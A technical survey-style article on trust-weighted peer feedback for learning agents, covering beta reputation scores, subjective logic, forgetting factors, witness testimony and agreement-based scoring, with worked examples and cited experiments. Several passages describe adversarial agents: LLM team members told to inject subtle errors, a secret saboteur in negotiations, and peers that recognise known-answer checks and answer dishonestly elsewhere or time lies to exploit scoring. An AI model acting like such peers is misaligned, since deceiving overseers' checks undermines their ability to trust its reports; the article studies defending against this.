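# Trust-weighted peer feedback in learning agents

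## What trust-weighted peer feedback is and why equal weights fail

In trust-weighted peer feedback, a learning agent takes feedback from several other agents and gives more weight to those it trusts more. It keeps a record of how each adviser's earlier feedback turned out and uses that record to decide how much the adviser's next rating or piece of advice counts. The learning agent may be a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model. Its advisers may be people, other programs, or other copies of the same model.

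The *learner* is the agent whose behaviour or beliefs the feedback changes. A *peer* is another agent that gives the learner feedback, and a *critic* is a peer that judges the learner's work. The *trust score* is the learner's running estimate of how far it can rely on one peer's feedback, and the *weight* is the influence that feedback has on a single update. The learner computes the weight from the trust score, but the two numbers can differ greatly. For example, a critic that is wrong four times out of five has a low trust score, but a learner that knows this can give its feedback a large negative weight.

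### The feedback loop

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, built a small system that contains the whole loop. Their learner moves about a grid of 100 squares, looking for a goal and avoiding cliffs. It learns by reinforcement, which means that it comes to favour the actions that earn reward. The reward comes from five simulated trainers of imperfect judgement, and one turn of the loop runs like this:

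1. The learner acts: it steps to a neighbouring square.
2. The peers respond. Each trainer gives a verdict, good or bad, on whether that was the best step to take.
3. The learner combines the verdicts, giving more weight to trainers with higher trust scores, and works out which verdict is more probably correct. That verdict becomes the reward.
4. The learner updates its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation.
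5. The learner revises the trust scores. Trainers that sided with the combined verdict gain some favourable evidence and the others some unfavourable evidence, in an amount that grows with the margin of the decision.

The last step is easy to get wrong because nobody in the grid holds the right answers. The learner uses the trainers' combined verdict instead, so a trainer earns trust by agreeing with trainers that the learner already trusts. Guo and colleagues therefore have to assume that more than half of the trainers do better than chance. Other designs use an outside check. A stronger model may grade the result, or the system's owner may mix in *known-answer checks*, items whose right answer the owner already has. Mistakes at this step can also lead to more mistakes, because a bad critic that has gained weight influences what the learner does next, including the work on which the learner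 will later judge its critics.

The trainers in the grid can only answer good or bad. Other peers give a rating on a scale, a pairwise preference (this attempt is better than that one), a recommended action, a value estimate or a written argument. A value estimate is a number for how much reward the learner can expect from here on. (The part of an "actor-critic" algorithm that produces such numbers also goes by the name of critic, an unrelated use of the word.)

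The form of feedback limits how much useful information a learner can recover from a bad peer. If a peer always prefers the worse of two attempts, the learner can reverse the preference and lose no information. If its ratings always run two points high, the learner can subtract two. But if a peer that is always wrong recommends one of ten actions, the learner can rule out only that action and still has nine to choose from. There is also no obvious way to turn a misleading essay into a sound one by negating it, and an argument can change the learner's judgment before the learner has applied any weight to it.

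### Where the idea comes from

Strangers who trade over the internet have no mutual acquaintances to ask about each other. Jøsang and Ismail, who modeled reputation mathematically, trace the first reputation schemes on the web to auction sites such as eBay. In a later survey, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd describe the basic idea as letting parties rate each other, for example after a sale, and combining the ratings of each party into a score that helps others decide whether to deal with that party.

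Problems with raters appeared early. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined eBay data from 1999 and found that feedback was almost always positive, far more often than could reasonably be expected, and that the ratings buyers and sellers gave each other were highly correlated. Feedback profiles still predicted how traders would behave, although eBay's own summary figure was far from the best predictor available. Marketplace scores help buyers decide whom to deal with, and trust-weighted feedback uses the same kind of score to decide how far to believe each rater.

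The question arose in reinforcement learning because good human feedback is expensive, and several mediocre trainers are easier to find than one excellent trainer. An earlier algorithm, Advise, could use right-or-wrong judgments from a single trainer, but it had to be given the trainer's accuracy in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) removed both restrictions with a learner that uses feedback from several trainers and estimates each one's reliability as it learns. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise preferences and allows trust to be negative, in which case the learner reverses the expert's preferences.

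Teams of language models are the newest setting. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every member of a team the same initial credibility score. After the team answers a question, a judge grades the answer, and each member's score changes based on the grade and how much that member contributed. In one test, three of five members had instructions to inject subtle errors into school mathematics problems. The coordinating model got 75.5% right when it had the credibility scores and 65% when it didn't.

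### Five critics

Suppose that five critics, A to E, each approve or reject a learner's work.

| Critic | Approves good work | Rejects bad work | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | accurate |
| B | 60% | 60% | noisy |
| C | 100% | 50% | biased |
| D | 100% | 100%, but 0% where its own interest is at stake | exploitative |
| E | 20% | 20% | anti-aligned |

B is a *noisy critic*, meaning that its errors are random, with no bias in any direction. These errors cancel out as more opinions are combined. A majority of 101 critics like B, each judging independently, would be right about 98% of the time. A single critic like B provides only a little information, so it makes sense to discount its feedback rather than ignore it.

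C is a *biased critic*, meaning that its errors consistently lean one way, whether intentionally or not. Adding more critics like C doesn't correct the bias, since a majority of 101 independent ones would still reject bad work only half the time. Treating C's two verdicts differently does help. C never rejects good work, so anything it rejects must be bad. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because if half of all the work is bad, a third of what C approves is bad.

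E is an *anti-aligned critic*, one whose feedback is reliably the opposite of the truth. If the learner inverts E's verdicts, they are right 80% of the time, which makes E much more informative than B. In a small version of Pac-Man, Yamagata and colleagues found that a trainer that was right 20% of the time taught the learner about as well as one that was right 80% of the time, once the learner had estimated how reliable each was. When the learner instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, it performed much worse.

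Hosseini and colleagues saw something similar with five simulated experts teaching a simulated body to walk. After 500 comparisons, a learner taught by two accurate experts, two noisy ones and one reversed one reached a reward of 533. When a third noisy expert replaced the reversed one, the reward was 263. The panel with the reversed expert did better in three of the four pairs of panels they could match this way, though the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

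Inversion requires a *reliable majority*, meaning that accurate peers outnumber systematically adverse ones, because a learner cannot tell from preferences alone which group is reversed. In a simpler synthetic test with three reversed experts and one accurate one, Hosseini and colleagues' learner failed in all 200 runs to recover the true ranking.

D, the *exploitative critic*, chooses its feedback to move the learner towards its own gain. Its verdicts are perfect when its interest isn't involved, so discounting D wastes good feedback, and inverting D would be worse. D's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this bias either. Suppose its interest comes up in one item out of ten, and half of those items are bad. D is then right 95% of the time, and a learner that keeps a single score per critic will trust D more than A. Yamagata and colleagues average each trainer's reliability over all situations,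 and they leave trainers who are unreliable only in some situations to future work.

Unlike noise, D may also react to the weights. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a user who answers 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale to pull the overall rating towards his true rating. They also cite weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

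### An equal vote on one bad item

Now suppose the learner submits bad work that touches D's interest. Each critic judges independently and gets one vote, and the majority decides. D approves the work. The other four reject it with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and at least three of them must reject it for it to fail. All four reject it with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.054. Exactly three reject it with probability 0.312, of which 0.216 comes from the case where A, B and C reject it and E approves. The panel therefore rejects the work with probability 0.366, whereas A alone would reject it with probability 0.9.

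The panel approves good work with probability 0.968, more often than A does, because C and D always vote for good work and only one more vote is needed. It rejects bad work in which D has no stake with probability 0.796. It fails mostly on bad work that serves D, approving nearly two thirds of it. This is worse for a learner than the single figure suggests, because the learner learns from what the panel approves.

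Treating different kinds of critics differently recovers part of the loss. Inverting E's vote alone raises the chance of rejecting the item from 0.366 to 0.654. Dropping C and D as well raises it to 0.876, with equal votes for A, B and the inverted E, which are all better than chance. That is still below A alone, because B and the inverted E can outvote A when both are wrong. Even a panel without bias or self-interest therefore needs to give larger weights to the critics that are right more often.

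Equal weighting does the same damage in experiments with actual learners. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on preferences from four experts, one of whom always favoured the worse attempt. With an established algorithm that weights all experts equally, the arm's success rate stayed near zero. With signed trust values, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a learner that received the true reward. The adverse expert was simulated, and its consistent reversal made its feedback the easiest kind of adversarial feedback to invert.

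Hao and Duan prove a result about labellers with motives, using *regret*, the extra squared error that a system builds up over many rounds compared with the best single labeller in hindsight. If the system takes a plain average or a median, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round doesn't shrink towards zero. If it instead cuts each labeller's weight according to that labeller's past errors, regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and the average extra error per round does shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that the system learns after each round which response people really preferred.

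Language models working in a team can average their views even when no voting rule tells them to. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and gave one member the official answer. The teams' error was 79% larger than that member's. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, the figure was 82%, which is no real change given the spread of the results. In the transcripts, members proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and everyone else's, and the more they did so, the worse the team did.

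Equal weights still have some advantages. Pappu and colleagues also gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, and the teams performed almost as well. They hypothesize that the habit of compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. In a test with 50 simulated trainers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, Guo and colleagues found one condition in which simple voting slightly outperformed their trust-weighted method. In that condition, all the trainers were equally reliable and none was right more than 75% of the time, so any differences in their trust scores could only have come from chance.

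## Turning a peer's record into a trust score

Suppose the learner can check each of a peer's verdicts soon after the peer gives it. (Many learners cannot, which is a separate problem.) The learner then has a record of r right verdicts and s wrong ones for each peer. From this record, it must estimate how likely the peer's next verdict is to be right.

The plain fraction of right verdicts, r/(r + s), works badly for short records. A peer whose only verdict was right would score 100%, and a new peer would have no score.

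### The beta reputation score

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids both problems by assuming, before any evidence, that the peer's accuracy is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the peer's true accuracy is p and its verdicts are independent, the probability of a record with r right and s wrong verdicts is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Since every value of p was equally likely at the start, the same expression gives the relative probability of each p once the record is in. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, and the trust score is its mean. To find the mean, divide the integral of pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ by the integral of pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, over the range from 0 to 1. The integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so nearly everything cancels and leaves

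trust score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every peer starts with one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one. A new peer scores 0.5, a peer with a single right verdict scores 0.67, and a peer with seven right and one wrong scores 0.8. The imaginary verdicts matter less as the real record grows.

Jøsang and Ismail had online merchants in mind, so their r and s don't have to be whole numbers. A partly satisfactory sale can add half a unit to each, and an expensive sale can add more than a cheap one. A learner could likewise add more to s when a critic misjudges an important piece of work. They also rescale the score to run from −1 to 1, as (r − s)/(r + s + 2). For yes-or-no verdicts, a score of zero means the peer does no better than chance, and a clearly negative score means its verdicts are worth inverting. If several observers have checked the same peer, the learner can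 add their counts together, as long as no observation is counted twice.

### Why the mean is not enough

A critic that got 8 of 10 verdicts right has a trust score of 0.75, and one that got 80 of 100 right has a similar score of 0.79, but the first score is much less certain. The standard deviation of the beta distribution, which measures how far the true accuracy may plausibly lie from the score, is 0.12 for the first critic and 0.04 for the second. With 95% probability, the first critic's accuracy lies between 0.48 and 0.94, and the second's between about 0.71 and 0.87. The chance that a critic is worse than a coin toss is 3% for the first and less than one in a billion for the second.

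A learner that stores only the mean can't tell these cases apart, and it needs to in at least two situations. One is when it updates a score after a new verdict, because one more mistake lowers the first critic's score from 0.75 to 0.69 but the second critic's only from 0.794 to 0.786. The other is when it chooses which critic to ask next, because a little-known critic may be better than the current favourite.

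*MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) uses the uncertainty for this second purpose. Its system hires advisers who charge different prices. For each adviser, it draws a random accuracy from that adviser's beta distribution and estimates what the adviser would add to the decision if that accuracy were correct. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives little-known advisers a chance because their draws vary widely. Of the two critics above, the one with only ten checks would get the higher draw about 40% of the time. As evidence builds up, the draws settle near the mean and the system stops choosing the weaker advisers. It stops hiring for a decision when the next adviser's expected contribution is worth less than its price, so it may buy several opinions on a large loan, where a mistake is expensive, but only one on a small loan.

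### Subjective logic

Subjective logic splits trust into three parts that add up to 1, which keeps the amount of evidence visible. For a critic who has been right r times and wrong s times, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). A critic who was right 8 times out of 10 has belief 0.67, disbelief 0.17 and uncertainty 0.17. A critic who was right 80 times out of 100 has 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

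To get a single score, the learner multiplies the uncertainty by the *base rate*, the accuracy it expects of a peer it knows nothing about, and adds the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives exactly the beta score: 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.75. *PaTAS* (2025), a framework for tracing trust through neural networks, gives the general form, in which an adjustable number W replaces the 2. A larger W makes the score move away from the base rate more slowly. With W = 10 and a base rate of 0.5, a record of 8 out of 10 gives a score of only 0.65.

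The uncertainty figure reflects the amount of evidence and isn't an error bar. It roughly halves each time the record doubles, while the standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of about 1.4. After 100 checks, the uncertainty is 0.02, but the standard deviation is still twice as large.

### A worked algorithm

The grid-world learner that Guo and colleagues described in 2022 uses these three numbers to combine good-or-bad verdicts from several trainers. Suppose it has eight verdicts' worth of evidence on each of three trainers. Anna has eight right and none wrong, so her score is 0.9. Ben and Carl each have five right and three wrong, so both score 0.6. Anna calls the learner's latest step good, and Ben and Carl call it bad.

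1. The learner works out the answer by Bayes' rule, which treats the scores as true accuracies and multiplies them. If the step is good, Anna is right and the others are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is bad, the product is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The step is therefore good with probability 0.80.
2. It also takes a weighted vote, which simply adds the scores on each side. Anna has 0.9 of a total of 2.1, so the vote gives "good" only 0.43.
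3. It mixes the two results according to the trainers' average uncertainty, here 0.2. The vote gets a weight of 0.2 and Bayes' rule gets 0.8, for a combined probability of 0.73. The learner treats the step as good.
4. It updates the records by the margin between the two answers, 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.45. Anna's right count goes up by 0.45, and so do Ben's and Carl's wrong counts. With an answer key, each count would go up by a full 1.

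The learner uses the vote because Bayes' rule treats the scores as accurate, which is dangerous when they are based on little evidence. But when a trainer with a score of 0.2 says "good", the vote still adds 0.2 to the "good" side, while Bayes' rule counts the verdict as evidence for "bad". The learner therefore starts to invert the verdicts of anti-aligned trainers only as its uncertainty falls and it relies more on Bayes' rule.

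Guo and colleagues tested 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered only about a tenth of the questions, so a typical question had five answers. Across 300 combinations of average trainer accuracy and spread, they compared the mixture with majority voting, weighted voting and Bayes' rule alone. The mixture was significantly more accurate in 487 of the 900 comparisons. Bayes' rule alone gave less stable results, and the voting methods fell behind as the trainers' accuracy varied more.

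In the grid, the learner also stored old verdicts and recalculated them with its latest trust scores whenever it came back to the same choice. It was more likely to ask the trainers again when the recalculated answer was less certain. A version that asked every time made around ten times as many queries and learned a worse policy at most levels of trainer accuracy, partly because new wrong answers could overturn old right ones. With trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the full system got about 90% of the way to the best policy, compared with about 70% for a learner with a single trainer. These results come from a small simulation in 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work with people or language models as trainers.

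### How slowly noise clears

Suppose a critic is right 60% of the time, and its record after n checks shows exactly that rate. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) to either side of 0.6. The learner therefore needs about 92 checks before the lower end rises above 0.5 and it can say with confidence that the critic is better than a coin flip.

Even that number is optimistic, because the record will often show less than 60%. After 92 checks, the learner has about a 50% probability of ruling out chance, and it needs roughly 190 checks to raise that to 80%. The number also depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. By the first method of counting, a critic with 55% accuracy takes about 380 checks, one with 70% takes about 20, and one with 80% takes fewer than ten. The figures are the same for critics equally far below chance, so a strongly anti-aligned critic is as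 easy to spot as a good one.

A short record can also make a mediocre critic look good. On ten checks, a 60%-accurate critic gets eight or more right 17% of the time. If a learner tests five such critics and keeps the best, there is a 60% chance that the best one got eight or more right. An 80%-accurate critic, on the other hand, gets fewer than eight right about a third of the time. Suppose one critic in ten is 80% accurate and the rest are 60% accurate. Then fewer than a third of the critics that get at least eight right are 80% accurate. A learner that knows how accurate critics typically are should use that as the base rate, instead of 0.5, and give it a sizeable W.

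This is a problem for the 2022 algorithm. After ten units of evidence, the average uncertainty is 0.17, so Bayes' rule already has 83% of the influence, even though the scores it multiplies could easily be off by 0.15.

### Peers that change

Everything so far assumes that a peer's accuracy stays the same. If it changes, a long record makes the score slow to adjust. A critic that was right in 80 of 100 verdicts and then drops to 20% accuracy will keep a score above 0.5 for about another 100 verdicts.

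Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies both old counts by this factor before adding each new verdict. With a factor of 0.9, the latest verdict counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. A factor of 1 gives all verdicts equal weight, while a factor of 0 keeps only the latest.

They tried this on a merchant with 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls back to 0.5 only after all 25 bad reports. By their formula, a forgetting factor of 0.9 brings it below 0.5 after seven bad reports and to 0.14 after all 25.

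Forgetting keeps the learner from ever becoming very sure of a peer's reliability. With a factor of 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the evidence never exceeds ten verdicts' worth, however long the record. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) proves such a limit for forgetting factors in general. Even a perfect critic can't score above 11/12 with a factor of 0.9, and an 80%-accurate one will hover around 0.75, the same score as a critic with 8 of 10 right. A factor of 0.99 raises the limit to a hundred verdicts' worth.

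| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Most evidence the learner can hold | 10 verdicts | 100 verdicts |
| Typical fluctuation (standard deviation) for an 80%-accurate peer | about 0.09 | about 0.03 |
| Verdicts until old evidence loses half its weight | 7 | 69 |

(The fluctuation is that of the weighted fraction of right verdicts. The two imaginary verdicts bring the first figure down to about 0.08 in the score itself.)

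The slower factor makes the score three times steadier, but the score takes ten times as long to react. The faster factor may be useless for a weak critic. With a factor of 0.9, a critic whose accuracy stays at 60% will have a score below 0.5 nearly a fifth of the time, and further checks will not reduce that share.

ElSalamouny and colleagues found no good method in the literature for choosing the forgetting factor. They discuss a suggestion to set it to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of verdicts over which the peer's behaviour stays constant, but nobody had explained how to estimate m. They compare forgetting with a fuller *hidden Markov model*, in which a peer switches between unseen states with different accuracies. For example, a peer might spend long stretches in a reliable state and occasionally slip into a bad one. They derive a formula for how much accuracy forgetting loses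 relative to that model, and find that the loss depends heavily on how stable the peer is. If the peer never changes, forgetting only discards good evidence. A peer that knows the factor can also time its lies to exploit it.

Forgetting doesn't help with a peer whose accuracy depends on the task. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) warns that a language model's past performance may not predict how it does on a new kind of problem, and treats the beta score as a baseline to improve on. The paper's system keeps the history but lowers an agent's influence if the agent's current answer looks poor.

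The older beta score can still work with language models. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. In one version, each agent listed good and bad observations about the others after every game, such as a compromise that another party confirmed. A beta score with a forgetting factor, calculated from these lists, reliably identified the saboteur. Trust-aware agents in general could do so within a few games, but they didn't reach significantly more agreements until the researchers also told them how to use their trust scores. With that guidance, trust raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points.

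### Adding other peers' testimony

Checks take a lot of time and resources, so a learner may want to ask other peers what they know about a critic. A peer that reports on another peer is called a *witness*. The learner also needs to judge the witness, and a peer that judges work accurately may not tell the truth about its rivals.

Jøsang and Ismail adjust a witness's report by discounting, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) lists among the standard operators of subjective logic. The learner multiplies the belief and disbelief values in the witness's report by its own belief in the witness, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty.

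Discounting greatly reduces the weight of a witness's report. Suppose a witness has been right in 8 of 10 earlier reports, which gives it a belief of 0.67, and now reports that a critic got 80 of 100 verdicts right. After discounting, the learner has belief 0.52, disbelief 0.13 and uncertainty 0.35, and the critic scores 0.70. The witness's 100 checks count for less than four of the learner's own, and even a million would count for no more than four. The rule also turns distrust of a witness into uncertainty, so the learner ignores a witness that always lies, although it could learn something by inverting that witness's reports.

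The learner must then decide how to combine its own record with the testimony. Many systems weight the two equally. Another rule increases the weight of the learner's own record in proportion to its number of observations, until the record reaches a minimum sample size and testimony no longer counts. The formula sets that minimum at about 185 observations for estimating accuracy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, so ten of the learner's own checks would get only 5% of the weight. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Filtering trust opinions through reinforcement learning* that this rule assumes behaviour never changes, because a learner with enough observations stops listening to anyone else.

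An alternative, the Actor-Critic Trust model, learns from experience how to combine direct evidence with witness reports. In the model, a buyer chooses among service providers, but a learner choosing among critics faces the same problem. For each provider, the buyer computes a beta score from its own dealings and a weighted average of witness reports, then combines the two. It picks the provider with the best combined score and sees whether the job succeeds.

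After each job, the buyer compares the outcome with what each source alone would have recommended. In the simulations, a source received a reward of 1 if it was right and −10 if it was wrong. The buyer compares this reward with the source's running average and shifts weight towards sources that do better than usual. Because the penalty is so large, one job can shift the weights sharply. If both sources start with equal weight and running averages of zero, and the witnesses turn out wrong while the buyer's own record is right, the weight on the buyer's own record rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

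The buyer adjusts its weights on individual witnesses in a similar way, based on its profit or loss, and further penalizes witnesses who praised a provider that then failed. It keeps a separate weight for each pair of witness and provider, because a witness may be honest about most providers and lie about one.

Yu and colleagues simulated 1,000 mostly unreliable providers and 100 witnesses, of whom up to 80% lied. Each buyer had 200 jobs to fill. In the first test, they tuned only the balance between the two sources and gave all witnesses equal weight. They measured how far a buyer's average gain fell short of the best possible.

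| Rule that the tuned mixture replaced | Reduction in shortfall |
|---|---|
| Own record only | 32% |
| Testimony only | 23% |
| Half and half | 17% |
| Weight grows with own observations | 17% |
| Choice among a few preset mixtures | 15% |

Buyers that relied only on their own records did worst, even though lying witnesses couldn't affect them, because they had to discover the bad providers by hiring them. As more witnesses lied, the tuned buyers put more weight on their own records. When the witness weights adapted too, the shortfall was 9% of the best possible gain, compared with 13% for the better of two earlier methods that also filter testimony. When the lying witnesses worked with bad providers, the shortfall doubled to 18%, compared with 25% for the earlier method.

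The buyer has direct experience only of the providers it hires. Once a provider's score falls too low for the buyer to choose it, the buyer's own record of that provider stops changing, and the buyer can learn only from testimony that the provider has improved.

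## Judging peers when the right answer is hidden

Many learners can't check a peer's verdict because they have no right answer to compare it with. A program that asks others to review its proof or design often does so because it can't tell whether the work is good. It then has to score its peers against a substitute for the right answer. It can test them on a few items with known answers, count how often they agree with it or with each other, or follow their advice and wait for the results. Each of these methods can leave the learner confident in the wrong peers, but for different reasons.

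### Known-answer checks

The most direct substitute is to mix known-answer checks into the ordinary work and score each peer on those items alone. The beta score then works as before, but the evidence arrives slowly. It takes about 92 checks to tell a 60%-accurate critic from a coin-flipper, so if one item in twenty is a check, the critic has to judge about 1,840 items. For an 80%-accurate critic, the figure is about 140 items.

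The checks also have to look like the rest of the work. A peer that recognises them can answer them carefully and be careless or dishonest on everything else, and checks become easier to recognise each time the owner reuses them. Even secret checks measure accuracy only on the kinds of items somebody has answers for, which tend to be easier. Critic D from the first section lies on one item in twenty, where its own interest is at stake. Twenty checks drawn at random from all the work would miss every lie with probability 0.36. If the owner has no answers for the items that touch D's interest, no number of checks will reveal the lies.

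### Agreement with the learner

A learner without any checks can still compare a peer's answers with its own. Suppose that every item has two possible answers, that the learner is right with probability p and the peer with probability q, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability pq, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). (With only two answers, two wrong ones must match.) So

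agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A learner that is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80%-accurate peer on 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% of items, and with a guessing peer on 0.35 + 0.15 = 50%. The better peer agrees more often, so agreement gives some information about accuracy even when nobody has seen the right answers.

It is a weak signal, however. This learner would agree with a perfect peer only 70% of the time, so a trust score equal to the agreement rate would put perfection at 0.70. If the learner knows its own accuracy, perhaps from known-answer checks on itself, it can correct for this by solving the formula for q:

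q = (agreement rate − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If the learner's own accuracy is p = 0.7, an agreement rate of 0.62 implies that the peer's accuracy is 0.8. Correcting for the learner's errors doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The learner needs about 63 items to tell a 62% agreement rate from 50%, whereas with an answer key it would need about seven to tell an 80%-accurate peer from a guesser. A learner that guesses agrees with every peer half the time, so it can't use agreement to judge their accuracy.

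The comparison is easier when questions have more possible answers, because two wrong answers seldom match. With ten options and random errors, the same learner agrees with the peer who is right 80% of the time on 57% of items, and with a guesser on 10%.

The learner can also give more weight to the items it is surest about. It agrees with the peer that is right 80% of the time on 77% of the items where its own accuracy is 95%. Where its own accuracy is 55%, they agree on only 53% of items, close to the 50% expected from a peer that guesses. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people do this without being aware of any formula, by trusting advisers who agree with them when they feel confident.

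### What people do without feedback

To test the idea, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 70% right. After each judgment, one of four virtual advisers gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

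In this first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. People without feedback still let the accurate advisers influence them more, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups. When asked to rate the advisers directly, people without feedback also tended to rate the accurate ones higher, but in that group alone the effect of accuracy fell just short of statistical significance.

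In the second experiment, with 46 participants, the researchers removed the independence by programming each adviser to agree at different rates depending on whether the participant's first answer was right. That answer would typically be right in seven out of ten encounters.

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
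| Accurate, agreeable | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agreeable | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate but agreeable adviser repeats five out of six of the participant's mistakes, while the accurate but disagreeing one corrects the same proportion. A learner that counts agreements will prefer the first adviser, although the second is right more often and much more useful to it.

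Participants without feedback made this mistake, rating advisers who agreed with them as more competent. Accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings, but it did have a small effect on how much participants followed the advice, which is consistent with their weighting agreement by confidence. Feedback made accuracy matter much more, but even participants who heard the tone on every error gave advisers some extra credit for agreeing with them.

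A program that knows its own accuracy can sometimes notice that its peers' errors are not independent of its own. Independent peers can't agree with a 70%-accurate learner more than 70% of the time. If the learner puts the agreeable advisers' 80% into the formula for q, it gets an impossible accuracy of 125%. This warning sign is easy to miss, though. In a third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave three advisers the same accuracy, 70%, and the same agreement rate, 58%. One agreed more when the participant was confident, one agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third ignored confidence. Without feedback, people rated the adviser that shared their confident judgments highest, though its lead was reliable only over the adviser that ignored confidence. With feedback, they preferred the one that agreed more when they were unsure, which gave them more new information.

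### Agreement on unlabelled data

Machine-learning systems can compare opinions on thousands of items at once. In 2023, Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, described a group of agents that each have some labelled data of their own and all share a set of unlabelled items. Hospitals that can't exchange patient records might be in this position. Each round works as follows:

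1. Every agent predicts the class of every shared item, as a list of probabilities, and sends its predictions to the others.
2. Each agent measures how similar a peer's list is to its own on each item, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.
3. It averages these similarities, giving more weight to items on which its own prediction is confident. Specifically, it divides each similarity by the entropy of its own prediction, a measure of uncertainty. A 90/10 prediction counts about twice as much as a 60/40 one.
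4. It scales the results so that its weights on all agents, including itself, add up to 1.
5. It takes the weighted average of everyone's predictions as provisional labels for the shared items, and trains on those together with its own labelled data.

This is the agreement-in-confidence rule again, applied to probabilities. It can reduce a peer's weight but can't make it negative. If the learner predicts 90/10 and a peer predicts 10/90, the similarity is still 0.22, so the learner gives even a perfectly reversed peer some positive weight and never inverts its predictions.

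Fan and colleagues tested ten agents on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave two of the agents completely wrong training labels. The other eight reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with trust weights updated every round, 59.6% with equal weights and 47.0% when each trained alone. On a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 30.6%, 28.5% and 17.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling predictions, and trust added about one or two percentage points. When all ten agents had good data, equal weights did slightly better than trust weights on CIFAR-10, at 61.8% against 61.2%. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

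The method works as well as it does because every agent's own labels pull it towards the truth, and because the bad agents communicated honestly, as the researchers assume all agents do. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the weights become equal as the agents reach consensus. This stops any one agent from gaining ever more influence, but the final weights don't show who was right. A group that converged on a shared mistake would also end up with equal weights.

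### Agreement among peers

If several peers judge the same items, the learner can assess them without having an opinion of its own. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979 for medical records, where different clinicians may record different answers from the same patient. It alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the observers' accuracies, using each estimate to update the other.

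Suppose three critics, X, Y and Z, each rate the same 20 pieces of work as good or bad. All three agree on nine. Z disagrees with the other two on five, Y on another five, and X on the remaining one.

1. Start by taking the majority's answer to each item as the truth. X then has 19 right out of 20, and Y and Z have 15 each, so their estimated accuracies are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75.
2. Use these accuracies to work out the answers again. On the item where X stands alone, the probability of these votes if X is right is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.059. If Y and Z are right, it is 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.028. Assuming that good and bad work are equally common, X is right with probability 0.68, so the method now overrules the majority. On the items where Y or Z is alone, the majority is right with probability 0.95, and where all agree, with probability 0.99.
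3. Estimate the accuracies again, using these probabilities in place of whole votes. X gets 0.68 of a right answer on the disputed item, and Y and Z get 0.32 each. The new estimates are about 0.96 for X and 0.71 for both Y and Z.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the next round, the probability that X is right on the disputed item rises to 0.78.

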